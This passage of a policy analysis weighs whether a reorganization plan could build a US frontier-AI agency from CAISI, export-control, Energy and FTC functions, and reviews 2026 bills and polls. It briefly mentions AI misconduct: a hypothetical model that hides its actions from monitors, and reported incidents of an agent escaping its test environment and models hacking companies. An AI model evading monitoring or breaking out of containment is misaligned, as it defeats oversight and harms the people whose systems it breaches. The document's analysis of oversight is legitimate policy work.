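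An appropriation can strengthen an office's legal position as well as pay its staff. The Congressional Research Service quotes a three-part test under which funding counts as approval of what an agency has done if the agency had at least arguable authority, Congress knew the specific facts, and the appropriation clearly granted the disputed power. A budget line for an AI office would therefore help it survive but would be unlikely to give it regulatory powers that nobody had mentioned.

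A successor could also weaken the office without closing it. In 1994 Congress created a Special Trustee to oversee the Interior Department's management of money and land held for Native Americans. Five years later the Secretary, Bruce Babbitt, placed a deputy of his own choosing between the trustee and most of the trustee's staff. The trustee, Paul Homan, resigned several days later, reportedly because he thought the change took away the independence Congress had given the office. An AI office created only by a Secretary's order would have even less protection.

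## Which federal AI functions a similar plan could move

A plan like Nixon's could bring together many of the federal employees who test AI models, but it could move very little power over the companies that build them. As of December 2026, most federal work on frontier AI depends on developers' cooperation. The powers that do bind developers come from laws on exports, national defense, nuclear secrets and unfair business practices. Congress wrote none of these laws to decide whether an AI model is safe to release.

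The table lists the main functions. Each budget figure is for fiscal year 2024 and, except for CAISI's, covers a whole agency that mostly does other work.

| Office | Function | Legal source | Staff and money | Can it compel a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Commerce Department | Testing models and drafting voluntary standards | General laws on federal standards work, including a 2020 law on AI | Up to $10 million; no staff figure | No |
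| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | Licensing exports of sensitive technology | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | $191 million | Yes, but its power over access to models is in dispute |
| Commerce Department, on the President's behalf | Collecting information from industry for national defense | Defense Production Act, section 705 | No separate figure | Yes, for information only, and only while the section is in force |
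| Energy Department | Testing models for nuclear risks and protecting weapons secrets | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | No separate figure | Only to protect secrets |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Deciding which models have advanced cyber capabilities | A June 2026 executive order | Classified | No |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Protecting civilian federal networks and advising companies | Homeland security and information security laws | $2.9 billion | Rarely |
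| Treasury Department | Running a clearinghouse for software flaws | The same executive order | No dedicated money | No |
| Federal Trade Commission | Stopping unfair or deceptive business practices | Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 | About 1,300 people and $426 million | Yes, if a practice may break the Act |

### CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The department set it up in November 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, just after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. No statute founded the institute. It relied on NIST's existing legal authority, including a 2020 law that requires NIST to develop voluntary AI standards and a framework for managing risk. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but the institute remained, and Commerce Secretary Howard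 Lutnick gave it its present name that June.

CAISI can test an American company's unreleased models only if the company agrees. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include every frontier developer. CAISI does not need permission to test models that anyone can download, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

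On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte of California that would put CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Enacting it would make CAISI harder for a later Secretary to close, but developers could still refuse to cooperate unless Congress also required them to.

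### The June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives most of the work on frontier models to security agencies. It does not mention CAISI, and it limits NIST's director to consulting on the rules for testing.

The order, as printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets up this process:

1. The Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
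2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."
3. A developer may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners."
4. The government and the developer choose the partners together.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out using this process to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI," according to Tech Policy Press, but this process gives the government no power like the Food and Drug Administration's to keep a drug off the market.

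The process also covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. A model without them would not be a covered frontier model, even if it helped people make a biological weapon or deceived its own users.

The White House finished the voluntary framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the tests or a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers assess the models and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

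The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that the voluntary arrangements could become something companies feel they must follow. Even then, a future agency could not fine a company for ignoring them. The order also provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request fiscal year 2027 funds for its clearinghouse.

CISA can issue binding directives only to civilian federal agencies. It could order a department to stop using an unsafe AI product on its network, but could not order the developer to stop selling it. The Defense Department likewise has influence as a customer. In early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to The Next Web's October 2026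 report *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. Such a designation can cost a company government business, but it does not bar the company from releasing models to the public.

On 29 September, Trump signed another AI order, which makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Technology companies signed a separate accord the same day. Basu (2026) summarizes part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

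### Export controls and the two-week shutdown

The government has already used export law once to take frontier models off the market. On 12 June 2026, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a license before any foreign person could access them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Another company had told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

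According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), officials had reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. Anthropic withdrew the model only after it received the letter. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos again. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release.

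The government got OpenAI to restrict a model simply by asking. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Mayer Brown describes a developer, evidently OpenAI, doing so that same June as a "short-term step." OpenAI had an obvious reason to agree, since a competitor's products were still under restriction.

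The legal basis for the letter was weak. Commerce relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that Commerce often sends confidential letters requiring a license, for example to companies selling chip equipment to China. But it calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

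Most of the legal argument is about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* starts from the rule that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if someone "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the code or the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Commerce had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

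Commerce's best reply is probably that access to a model allows distillation, in which a rival asks the model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If the rival can copy the model's abilities this way, access might amount to releasing the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

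Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that current law does not already allow this. A company with employees in Canada sued over the loss of Fable, arguing that the letter went beyond what the statute allows. Commerce withdrew the license requirement a week after the suit began, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

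A reorganization plan could transfer export licensing, but if access to a model is not an export, there is no power over access for the plan to transfer. In 1970 Chuck Elkins got around a similar doubt about radiation standards by describing what an office did. A court would be less likely to accept that solution for a power that Commerce used for 18 days and then withdrew.

Other laws would not have helped much. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a President restrict foreign transactions in an emergency, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the Act exempts "informational materials," and a developer could argue that a model's answers qualify.

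### The reporting rule proposed in 2024

The Defense Production Act contains the clearest federal power to demand information from an AI developer. Section 705 lets the President require reports, inspect records and issue subpoenas to carry out the Act, which mainly aims to keep American industry able to supply national defense. The Biden administration said in January 2024 that it had used the Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report to the Commerce Department, including on their safety tests.

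Commerce proposed a permanent version in September 2024. It would have required a company to report every quarter if it was training, or planned to train within six months, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The report would have covered the company's plans, its protections for the model's weights, and the results of any red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The rule would not have required a company to run those tests or to delay a model that failed them. Commerce never finalized the rule, and Trump rescinded the order behind it.

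A new administration could propose the rule again, but a developer could argue that tests for deception or bias have little to do with national defense. Section 705 is also temporary. Its last long renewal, in 2018, ran to 30 September 2025. The power exists after that date only if Congress has extended it, which a reorganization plan can't do.

This power belongs to the President, who could redelegate it to a new AI agency without a reorganization plan once the agency had a Senate-confirmed head.

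### Energy Department testing

The Energy Department has scientists who can tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, and most of them work with information that CAISI's staff could not legally see without a clearance. In 2024 the department's nuclear weapons agency began testing Anthropic's models for such answers. The department and its laboratories also joined a task force on national security testing led by the AI Safety Institute. A developer can refuse to take part in any of this testing.

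The department's legal power is strong but narrow. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about designing nuclear weapons secret, even if someone outside the government produced it. If anyone is about to disclose such information, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction. The government did so in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, and a judge blocked publication for several months. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. If tests showed that a model would give such a design to anyone who asked, the government could probably use the same provision to delay its release. The provision would not apply to a model that was dangerous for any other reason.

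### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC has the broadest authority, because its law covers most businesses. It can act against deceptive practices, such as telling customers that a model passed tests it failed. It can also act against unfair practices, meaning those likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh.

The commission can also order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies whose chatbots act as companions, asking how they tested for harm to children. These powers would be useful to an AI regulator. But the FTC protects consumers, and many of the worst possible harms from frontier AI would fall on people who had never bought or used the model.

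### Bills before Congress

Congress could make the inventory much stronger before a President sent any plan, since a plan could move whatever functions a new law created. According to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. The proposals on frontier models include the following:

- H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*.
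- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing program at the Energy Department. Developers could not deploy an advanced model without taking part, and would owe at least $1 million a day if they did.
- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.
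- A draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In October, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing AI (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

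None of these proposals seems to have become law by early December 2026. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that Congress had no consensus and the President still opposed regulation. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would do the most for a new agency, because it is the only one known to combine required testing, a bar on release and a large fine.

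### A draft plan

This draft follows the seven sections of Nixon's plan as closely as current law allows.

1. This plan establishes the Frontier AI Agency outside all existing departments. The President appoints its Administrator, a Deputy Administrator and up to three Assistant Administrators with the Senate's consent.
2. This plan transfers to the Administrator:
   - the functions that CAISI carries out under the laws governing NIST
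   - the Secretary of Commerce's functions under the Export Control Reform Act, so far as they concern frontier AI models
   - the Secretary of Energy's functions of testing such models for nuclear risks
   - the FTC's functions of investigating and stopping unfair or deceptive practices, so far as they concern the safety of such models
   - existing functions incidental to or necessary for these
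3. The Administrator may assign these functions to others in the Agency.
4. The budget director decides which staff, property, records and unspent money move with them.
5. The President may fill the new posts temporarily with people already in the executive branch.
6. This plan abolishes CAISI, which has no functions left.
7. This plan takes effect 60 days after its approval.

A separate order would delegate the President's power under section 705 to the Administrator. Another could give the Administrator a role in the voluntary framework, because an order created it.

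The draft leaves out the NSA, CISA and the Treasury's clearinghouse. Moving them would fail the Ash Council staff's test of necessity. The new agency could, for example, get the NSA's test results by agreement, and moving the NSA's testers would separate them from the classified work that makes them useful. The Energy Department also keeps its power over nuclear secrets, since it would be impractical to split off the part that applies to chatbots.

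Section 2 would be harder to write than Nixon's version. Most of the EPA's programs had their own statute, so his plan could name the statute. This draft has to separate AI from export and consumer laws that cover thousands of other products, which requires a legal definition of a frontier model. The June order's definition wouldn't work, because it is classified and concerns only cyber capabilities. With a vague definition, a company could argue that the old agency still regulated its model.

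Another drawback of splitting export controls is that, under the draft, one agency would license AI models and another would license the chips that run them. Commerce now considers models, chips and chip-making machines together when it decides what China may buy.

### A model that did badly in its tests

Suppose an American developer plans to release a new model in ten days. In the company's own tests, the model wrote working attacks on common software and sometimes hid its actions from the people monitoring it. Customers will use the model over the internet, and its weights will stay on the company's servers. The company has not joined the voluntary framework. Someone at the company tells the new Administrator about the tests.

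The agency could probably demand the results, but not under the laws it inherited from CAISI, which only let it ask. The Administrator's best option would be section 705, if Congress has kept it in force. It would be easy to argue that the attacks on software are connected to national defense, but the results on hidden behavior might be easier to withhold. Officials would first have to define the purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no other agency already had the information.

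Alternatively, the Administrator could use the powers taken from the FTC to demand documents and find out whether the company was about to mislead customers or expose them to serious injury. The company could contest either demand, and a court would probably take at least ten days to enforce it. Even a successful demand would produce only records the company already had. If the company had run no tests, the agency could not use these laws to order any.

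**Could the agency delay the release?** It could try, most quickly by sending a letter like Lutnick's in June, requiring a license for foreign access. The agency would need to show that the company was releasing controlled technology, but the company's customers would see only the model's answers. The agency might persuade a court that military intelligence services in China or Russia would use the attacks, but that would not easily justify keeping the model from an accountant in Canada.

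A developer that checked its users' identities could also comply by releasing the model on schedule to American citizens and permanent residents and applying for a license to serve everyone else. Anthropic had to shut out everyone because it had no quick way to identify foreigners.

The agency would have a better argument if the company intended to publish the weights, because giving foreigners the weights is much more like exporting technology than answering their questions is. It would probably have to act before publication, since the export rules make an exception for software that is already widely available.

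The FTC Act would let the agency ask a court to stop a practice that was about to break the law. This would work best if the company planned to advertise the model as safe. If the company published the bad test results and warned its customers, the FTC would have to argue that the release was unfair and that injuries from other people's attacks counted. A judge might agree, but would have little precedent for stopping a release on this ground. The Atomic Energy Act would not help, since the tests had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

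Revoking the clause in Executive Order 14409 that rules out licensing would not help either. The clause limits what officials may do under the order, but a President who revoked it would still need a statute that allowed licensing.

**Could the agency impose a fine?** It could not fine the company for releasing a model that did badly in tests, because no federal law forbids that. It could seek penalties only if the company broke one of the laws it had inherited:

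| What the company did | Law | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Willfully ignored a demand under section 705 | Defense Production Act | Up to $10,000 under the Act itself and a year in prison, after a criminal conviction |
| Gave foreigners access without a required license | Export Control Reform Act | A civil fine of $300,000, since raised for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more |
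| Failed to file a report the FTC had ordered | Federal Trade Commission Act | $100 a day in the 1914 text, since raised for inflation |
| Misled customers about safety for the first time | Federal Trade Commission Act | Usually an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys it |

The export fine is the only one that might worry a large developer, which could avoid it by successfully arguing that access is not an export.

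In practice, the company might still agree to wait. Most developers would rather not fight their government just before a major release, and Anthropic became much more cooperative after June. The Administrator could use that reluctance, but so could the officials who hold these powers today. Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules, Commerce may be able to act only through private, one-off directives. A critic quoted by Gizmodo said that an administration worried about dangerous models "should work with Congress to write laws to govern them."

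### What the EPA had that this agency would lack

The powers the EPA inherited were uneven, but they included pesticide registration, without which a company could not legally sell a pesticide across state lines. Under a similar law for AI, the developer in the example would have to submit its test results before the release, and the agency could block the release. No AI function in the inventory gives an agency comparable power.

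The fairest comparison is with the Air Quality Act of 1967, the weakest major law the EPA received. Even that law let the Administrator seek an immediate injunction in an emergency. The proposed AI agency would have no such power. To act, it would have to describe the danger as an export or an unfair business practice.

The EPA also started with far more people and money. Its programs had fewer than 5,600 employees and spent about $400 million in fiscal year 1970, which would be more than $3 billion today. CAISI had $10 million or less in 2024. The transfers from Commerce, Energy and the FTC would probably add a few hundred export specialists, nuclear scientists and lawyers at most, because most of those agencies' employees work on other things.

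### Which parts would break the rules

The table tests the draft against both sets of rules, assuming that Congress has renewed the expired authority with a workable deadline.

| Part of the draft | 1984 terms | H.R. 1295 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1: an agency outside the departments | Fails | Probably fails |
| Section 1: five new senior posts | Passes | Fails unless the plan cuts as many jobs elsewhere |
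| Section 2: functions from Commerce and Energy | Passes | Passes |
| Section 2: some of the FTC's functions | Passes, because the commission keeps the rest | Passes |
| Sections 3 to 5: delegation, staff, money and temporary officials | Pass | Pass, if they add no net jobs or spending |
| Section 6: abolishing CAISI | Passes, because its functions have moved | Passes |

The Administrator would surely want an eighth section, such as one letting the agency hold back any frontier model for 30 days to test it. That section would fail under both sets of rules, as it would have in 1970, because no existing law gives any official that power.

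The President could fix the problem with section 1 by putting the new agency inside the Commerce Department. But CAISI and the export control bureau are already in Commerce, and the Secretary could combine much of their AI work by departmental order, subject to any conditions in the spending laws. The plan would then be needed mainly to bring in the functions from Energy and the FTC.

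## The case for merging offices first and adding powers later

An agency assembled from today's AI offices could not keep a dangerous model off the market. But the EPA could not fine a factory for its smoke when it opened, and Congress gave it that power 29 days later. An advocate of the 1970 method can therefore concede that a merged AI agency would start out weak and still want to create it. The argument has four premises:

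1. AI experts are scarce, and the government wastes them by spreading them across several offices.
2. Officials make different decisions once their functions leave a department that promotes the industry.
3. Congress prefers to give new powers to an agency that already exists and that everyone can see.
4. Merging offices is faster than passing a law to regulate AI.

### Putting scarce experts together

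CAISI could use more people. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Meanwhile, the NSA decides which models have advanced cyber capabilities, and Energy Department scientists test for nuclear risks. The departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense run GOLD EAGLE, the software-flaw clearinghouse that opened in July, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

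Technology executives called the government's measures inconsistent and opaque after it restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June, according to *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查* (杨), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story. Companies might find one agency with one set of tests easier to deal with.

A merger could make some of these experts less useful, especially those at the Energy Department and the NSA, because they rely on the classified work around them. It would also slow the work. John Dingell predicted a year or two of delay at the EPA, and AI developers replace their leading models several times a year.

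A supporter could cite the 1970 merger, which put rival pesticide staffs under one Administrator who could settle their disagreements. Those staffs had been arguing over a single decision, whether a product could stay on the market. The AI offices, by contrast, mostly test for different dangers, and no official has to combine their results into a decision about a release. Until an official has to, agreements to share staff and findings would probably achieve most of what a merger could, with less disruption.

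### Moving regulators away from promoters

DDT is the best evidence for this premise, because the Agriculture Department had left it on the market and Ruckelshaus banned nearly all uses of it under the same law. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict of interest today, because it promotes American business while its CAISI tests American companies' products.

Yet in June 2026 Commerce did more to restrict frontier AI than any other agency. Its export letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer, and Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report "sharp pushback" from a bipartisan group in Congress. An advocate could answer that this was an emergency, and that a department that promotes an industry is more likely to be lenient in routine work, such as deciding whether to publish an embarrassing test result. That is plausible, but even one case like this is a reason to be cautious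 about predicting a department's decisions from its mission.

The more obvious threat to CAISI's independence now comes from the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. (The article uses a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) Moving CAISI out of Commerce would not protect it from that kind of pressure, because the President can now probably dismiss the head of almost any new agency. Cass Sunstein (2026) writes in *The AI Regulatory Commission* that the Supreme Court has thrown independent agencies "into the constitutional garbage heap."

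Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulations in the Obama White House, suggests that a President could publicly promise not to remove an AI regulator's members without cause, though he admits that nobody could enforce the promise. Jason Poulos, whose campaign for Congress in Massachusetts published *A Federal AI Authority*, proposes other protections, including dedicated funding and staggered terms. A reorganization plan could set terms of up to four years, but only a law could create a new source of funding.

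The comparison with DDT is weak for a more basic reason, which is that a bolder official at CAISI would have no power like the one Ruckelshaus used. Export licensing is the main function in the draft plan that has real legal force and sits in a department that promotes business, and Commerce has already shown that it will use that power.

### Giving Congress a place to put new powers

Between 1972 and 1986, Congress gave the EPA at least seven more major laws to administer. Supporters of merging first can argue that the agency's existence made those laws easier to write, because a member of Congress who wanted to regulate toxic chemicals didn't have to decide which department should do it.

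The air law is a poor example of this, since the House passed its bill before Nixon sent his plan, when the new powers would have gone to HEW. Congress also passed the job safety law in 1970 before the Labor Department set up OSHA to run it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Sunstein's example of a recent regulator, likewise began with an act of Congress that gave it powers.

Still, creating an AI agency first might end the disagreement over where to put oversight. Current proposals would put it in at least four places. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put it in the Energy Department, and Jay Obernolte's bill on CAISI would keep that office in Commerce. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want a new department. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft a plan for an industry-funded body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

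A merger would not settle this by itself, because congressional committees would have reason to keep new AI powers in the departments they oversee. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint House and Senate committee on AI safety, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Such a committee might do more than a merger to concentrate the work. Her model, though, is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which in 1970 sided with the nuclear industry in opposing EPA authority over radiation standards.

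Dingell's fear that the EPA would be a "placebo" applies more strongly to AI than it did to pollution. He was wrong mainly because a strong air bill was already close to passing. If Congress has no comparable AI bill, members could cite a merged agency as proof that they had acted, while developers remained free to ignore it.

### Whether merging is still faster

Nixon's plan took effect without Congress voting to approve it. A President who copied it now would need Congress to renew the reorganization authority, approve the plan and then pass another law to give the agency new powers. Unless Congress can agree only on a merger, it would be quicker to pass a single law that creates the agency and gives it those powers.

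Executive action is the fast alternative, but it can stall too. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order that called for the leading developers to have a self-regulatory organization. The draft circulated inside the administration for weeks and then stalled.

The only merger that could happen quickly is inside the Commerce Department, where the Secretary could combine CAISI with some export specialists by departmental order. This would pool scarce expertise. But the combined office would remain in a department that promotes business, and Congress might hardly notice it.

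### What people are proposing in 2026

The main proposals for a single AI agency would give it new powers from the start, without first merging existing offices. Sunstein writes that the United States needs an AI commission "and it needs it now." He would give it five members and let it investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He is unsure whether it should license models, and whether it should charge AI companies for its costs. He also suggests a report on AI's dangers within 90 days, one of the few things on his list that a merged agency could do without a new law.

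Sanders and Casar go much further. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that their bill would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Poulos wants an authority that could "block or withdraw any deployment."

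Obernolte, a California Republican, would strengthen what already exists. Besides his bill to put CAISI into law, he sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports. "Congress must ensure our regulatory framework keeps pace without undermining American innovation," he said in a statement quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This approach avoids the burden of a merger, and a later Congress could still move CAISI.

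Bessent's plan would instead create a new body to test AI models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The body would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), a private organization that polices stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar proposal the same week, and 杨 notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised it. But Finra's power over brokers depends on federal securities law. Without a comparable law for AI, the new body could bind only the companies that chose to join.

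People who would rely on existing laws and regulators have a reasonable case when AI is used in hospitals or banks, where officials already understand the business. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert and former Walmart executive, suggested to Newsweek that any limits might target particular harms or build on existing laws, such as those on product liability and exports. This approach works less well for frontier models, because a single model can write software, answer medical questions and help plan a cyberattack, and no one sector's regulator would see all of those uses.

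The White House wants less regulation of any kind. Its 2026 legislative blueprint advised Congress to avoid many AI rules beyond child safety and to stop states from interfering with a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance," as Field (2026) reports in *Trump takes another shot at dismantling state AI regulation*. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, doubts regulation because, he argues, technology executives write their own rules and fund the politicians who pass them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, as quoted by Newsweek.

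The Democrats who fought H.R. 1295 worried that it would let a President destroy agencies. Gerald Connolly warned about "filibuster-proof" plans in the same year that the EPA lost nearly a quarter of its staff, so the fear was not far-fetched. An AI regulator would face the same risk. If reorganization authority stayed in force, a President could assemble the agency under one Congress and a successor could break it up under the next, both with simple majorities. Congress could reduce the risk by allowing a single plan on AI and letting the authority expire, much as it did for several foreign affairs agencies in 1998.

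### What the polls show

Large majorities of Americans want more control over AI. The most relevant survey question, reported in *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, was about a new federal agency that would "monitor new AI programs and try to anticipate potential problems," recommend policies and "enforce regulation." Eight in ten respondents favored the agency, with little difference between the parties.

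Answers to less specific questions lean in the same direction. The table includes an AI Policy Institute poll reported in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, and results from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

| Source | View | All | Democrats | Republicans |
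|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation | Favor creating a new federal AI agency | 80% | 85% | 79% |
| Miami Herald | Support a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release | 68% | 76% | 64% |
| Navigator Research | Want more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| Labow | Think AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |

The figure probably overstates how firmly people support a new agency. The Program for Public Consultation chose questions about proposals that had already won support from both parties in earlier surveys, and the quoted wording mentions neither the agency's cost nor any effect on competition with China. The question also described an agency that could enforce rules, but one made only from today's offices mostly could not.

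Americans agree much less about who should be in charge. In a Fox News poll of registered voters reported by Balara (2025), 28 percent preferred the industry itself, 26 percent the states, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the President. Navigator Research found that respondents most trusted independent experts outside government and industry. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters want a "bipartisan government agency" to regulate AI, but after *Slaughter* a President could probably dismiss the other party's members.

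Trust in politicians is low. In the September poll that Labow describes, 31 percent approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. That could make Democratic voters wary of a regulator that Trump designed, even though they are the most eager for regulation.

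In May, 40 percent of voters told Fox News that federal action on AI regulation was extremely urgent, and another 37 percent called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Fox News Poll*). But Navigator Research found that people still ranked AI below inflation and the economy. Concern about pollution had brought enormous crowds to Earth Day events by spring 1970, while concern about AI has so far been most visible in polls and election campaigns.

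### The incidents and Washington's response

Security incidents in the summer of 2026 gave Congress several reasons to act. An unreleased OpenAI agent escaped its closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Tech Policy Press (2026) describes the federal response as "piecemeal."

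By mid-September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Sanders later declared that AI had become a national emergency. By December, lawmakers were also trying to deal with a growing risk of cyberattacks, according to Newsweek.

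Like the Santa Barbara oil spill, these incidents tied a general worry to specific failures by named companies. But television could show oiled beaches and dying birds for weeks after the spill, and break-ins between computers are harder to show. Henry Jackson also had an environmental bill ready in 1969 that both parties could support, while in 2026 members of Congress had dozens of AI bills and no agreement on which to pass.

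State law is one of the main obstacles. In June, two weeks after Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan offered their draft overriding state AI laws, more than 130 unions and advocacy groups asked congressional leaders to reject it, according to Demand Progress's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Many of the people who most want AI rules would rather keep the states' rules than have weak federal ones replace them.

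In January 2027 Democrats will take control of both the House and the Senate. Representatives George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, are already setting up a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Whitesides told Newsweek that doing nothing or banning AI is "a false choice." Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects the next few months to be "an intense time for AI legislation" and plans to lobby for strong rules.

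A Republican President also faced a Democratic Congress in 1970, but Nixon had a reason to send Congress a plan because he was competing with Edmund Muskie for credit on pollution. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, even from leaders of the AI industry. Merging offices first would depend on him, because only a President can submit a reorganization plan. The new Congress could renew the reorganization authority and never receive a plan for an AI agency. It would also have to trust Trump with that authority, after two years in which Democrats and unions fought his efforts to shrink the government.

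### How far the AI bills have come

The clean air bill had passed the House almost unanimously by the summer of 1970, whereas no bill to regulate frontier developers seems to have passed either chamber of Congress by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Progress |
|---|---|
| Bill to put CAISI into law | The House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, with five original cosponsors |
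| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025 |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Its sponsors announced it on 23 September 2026 |

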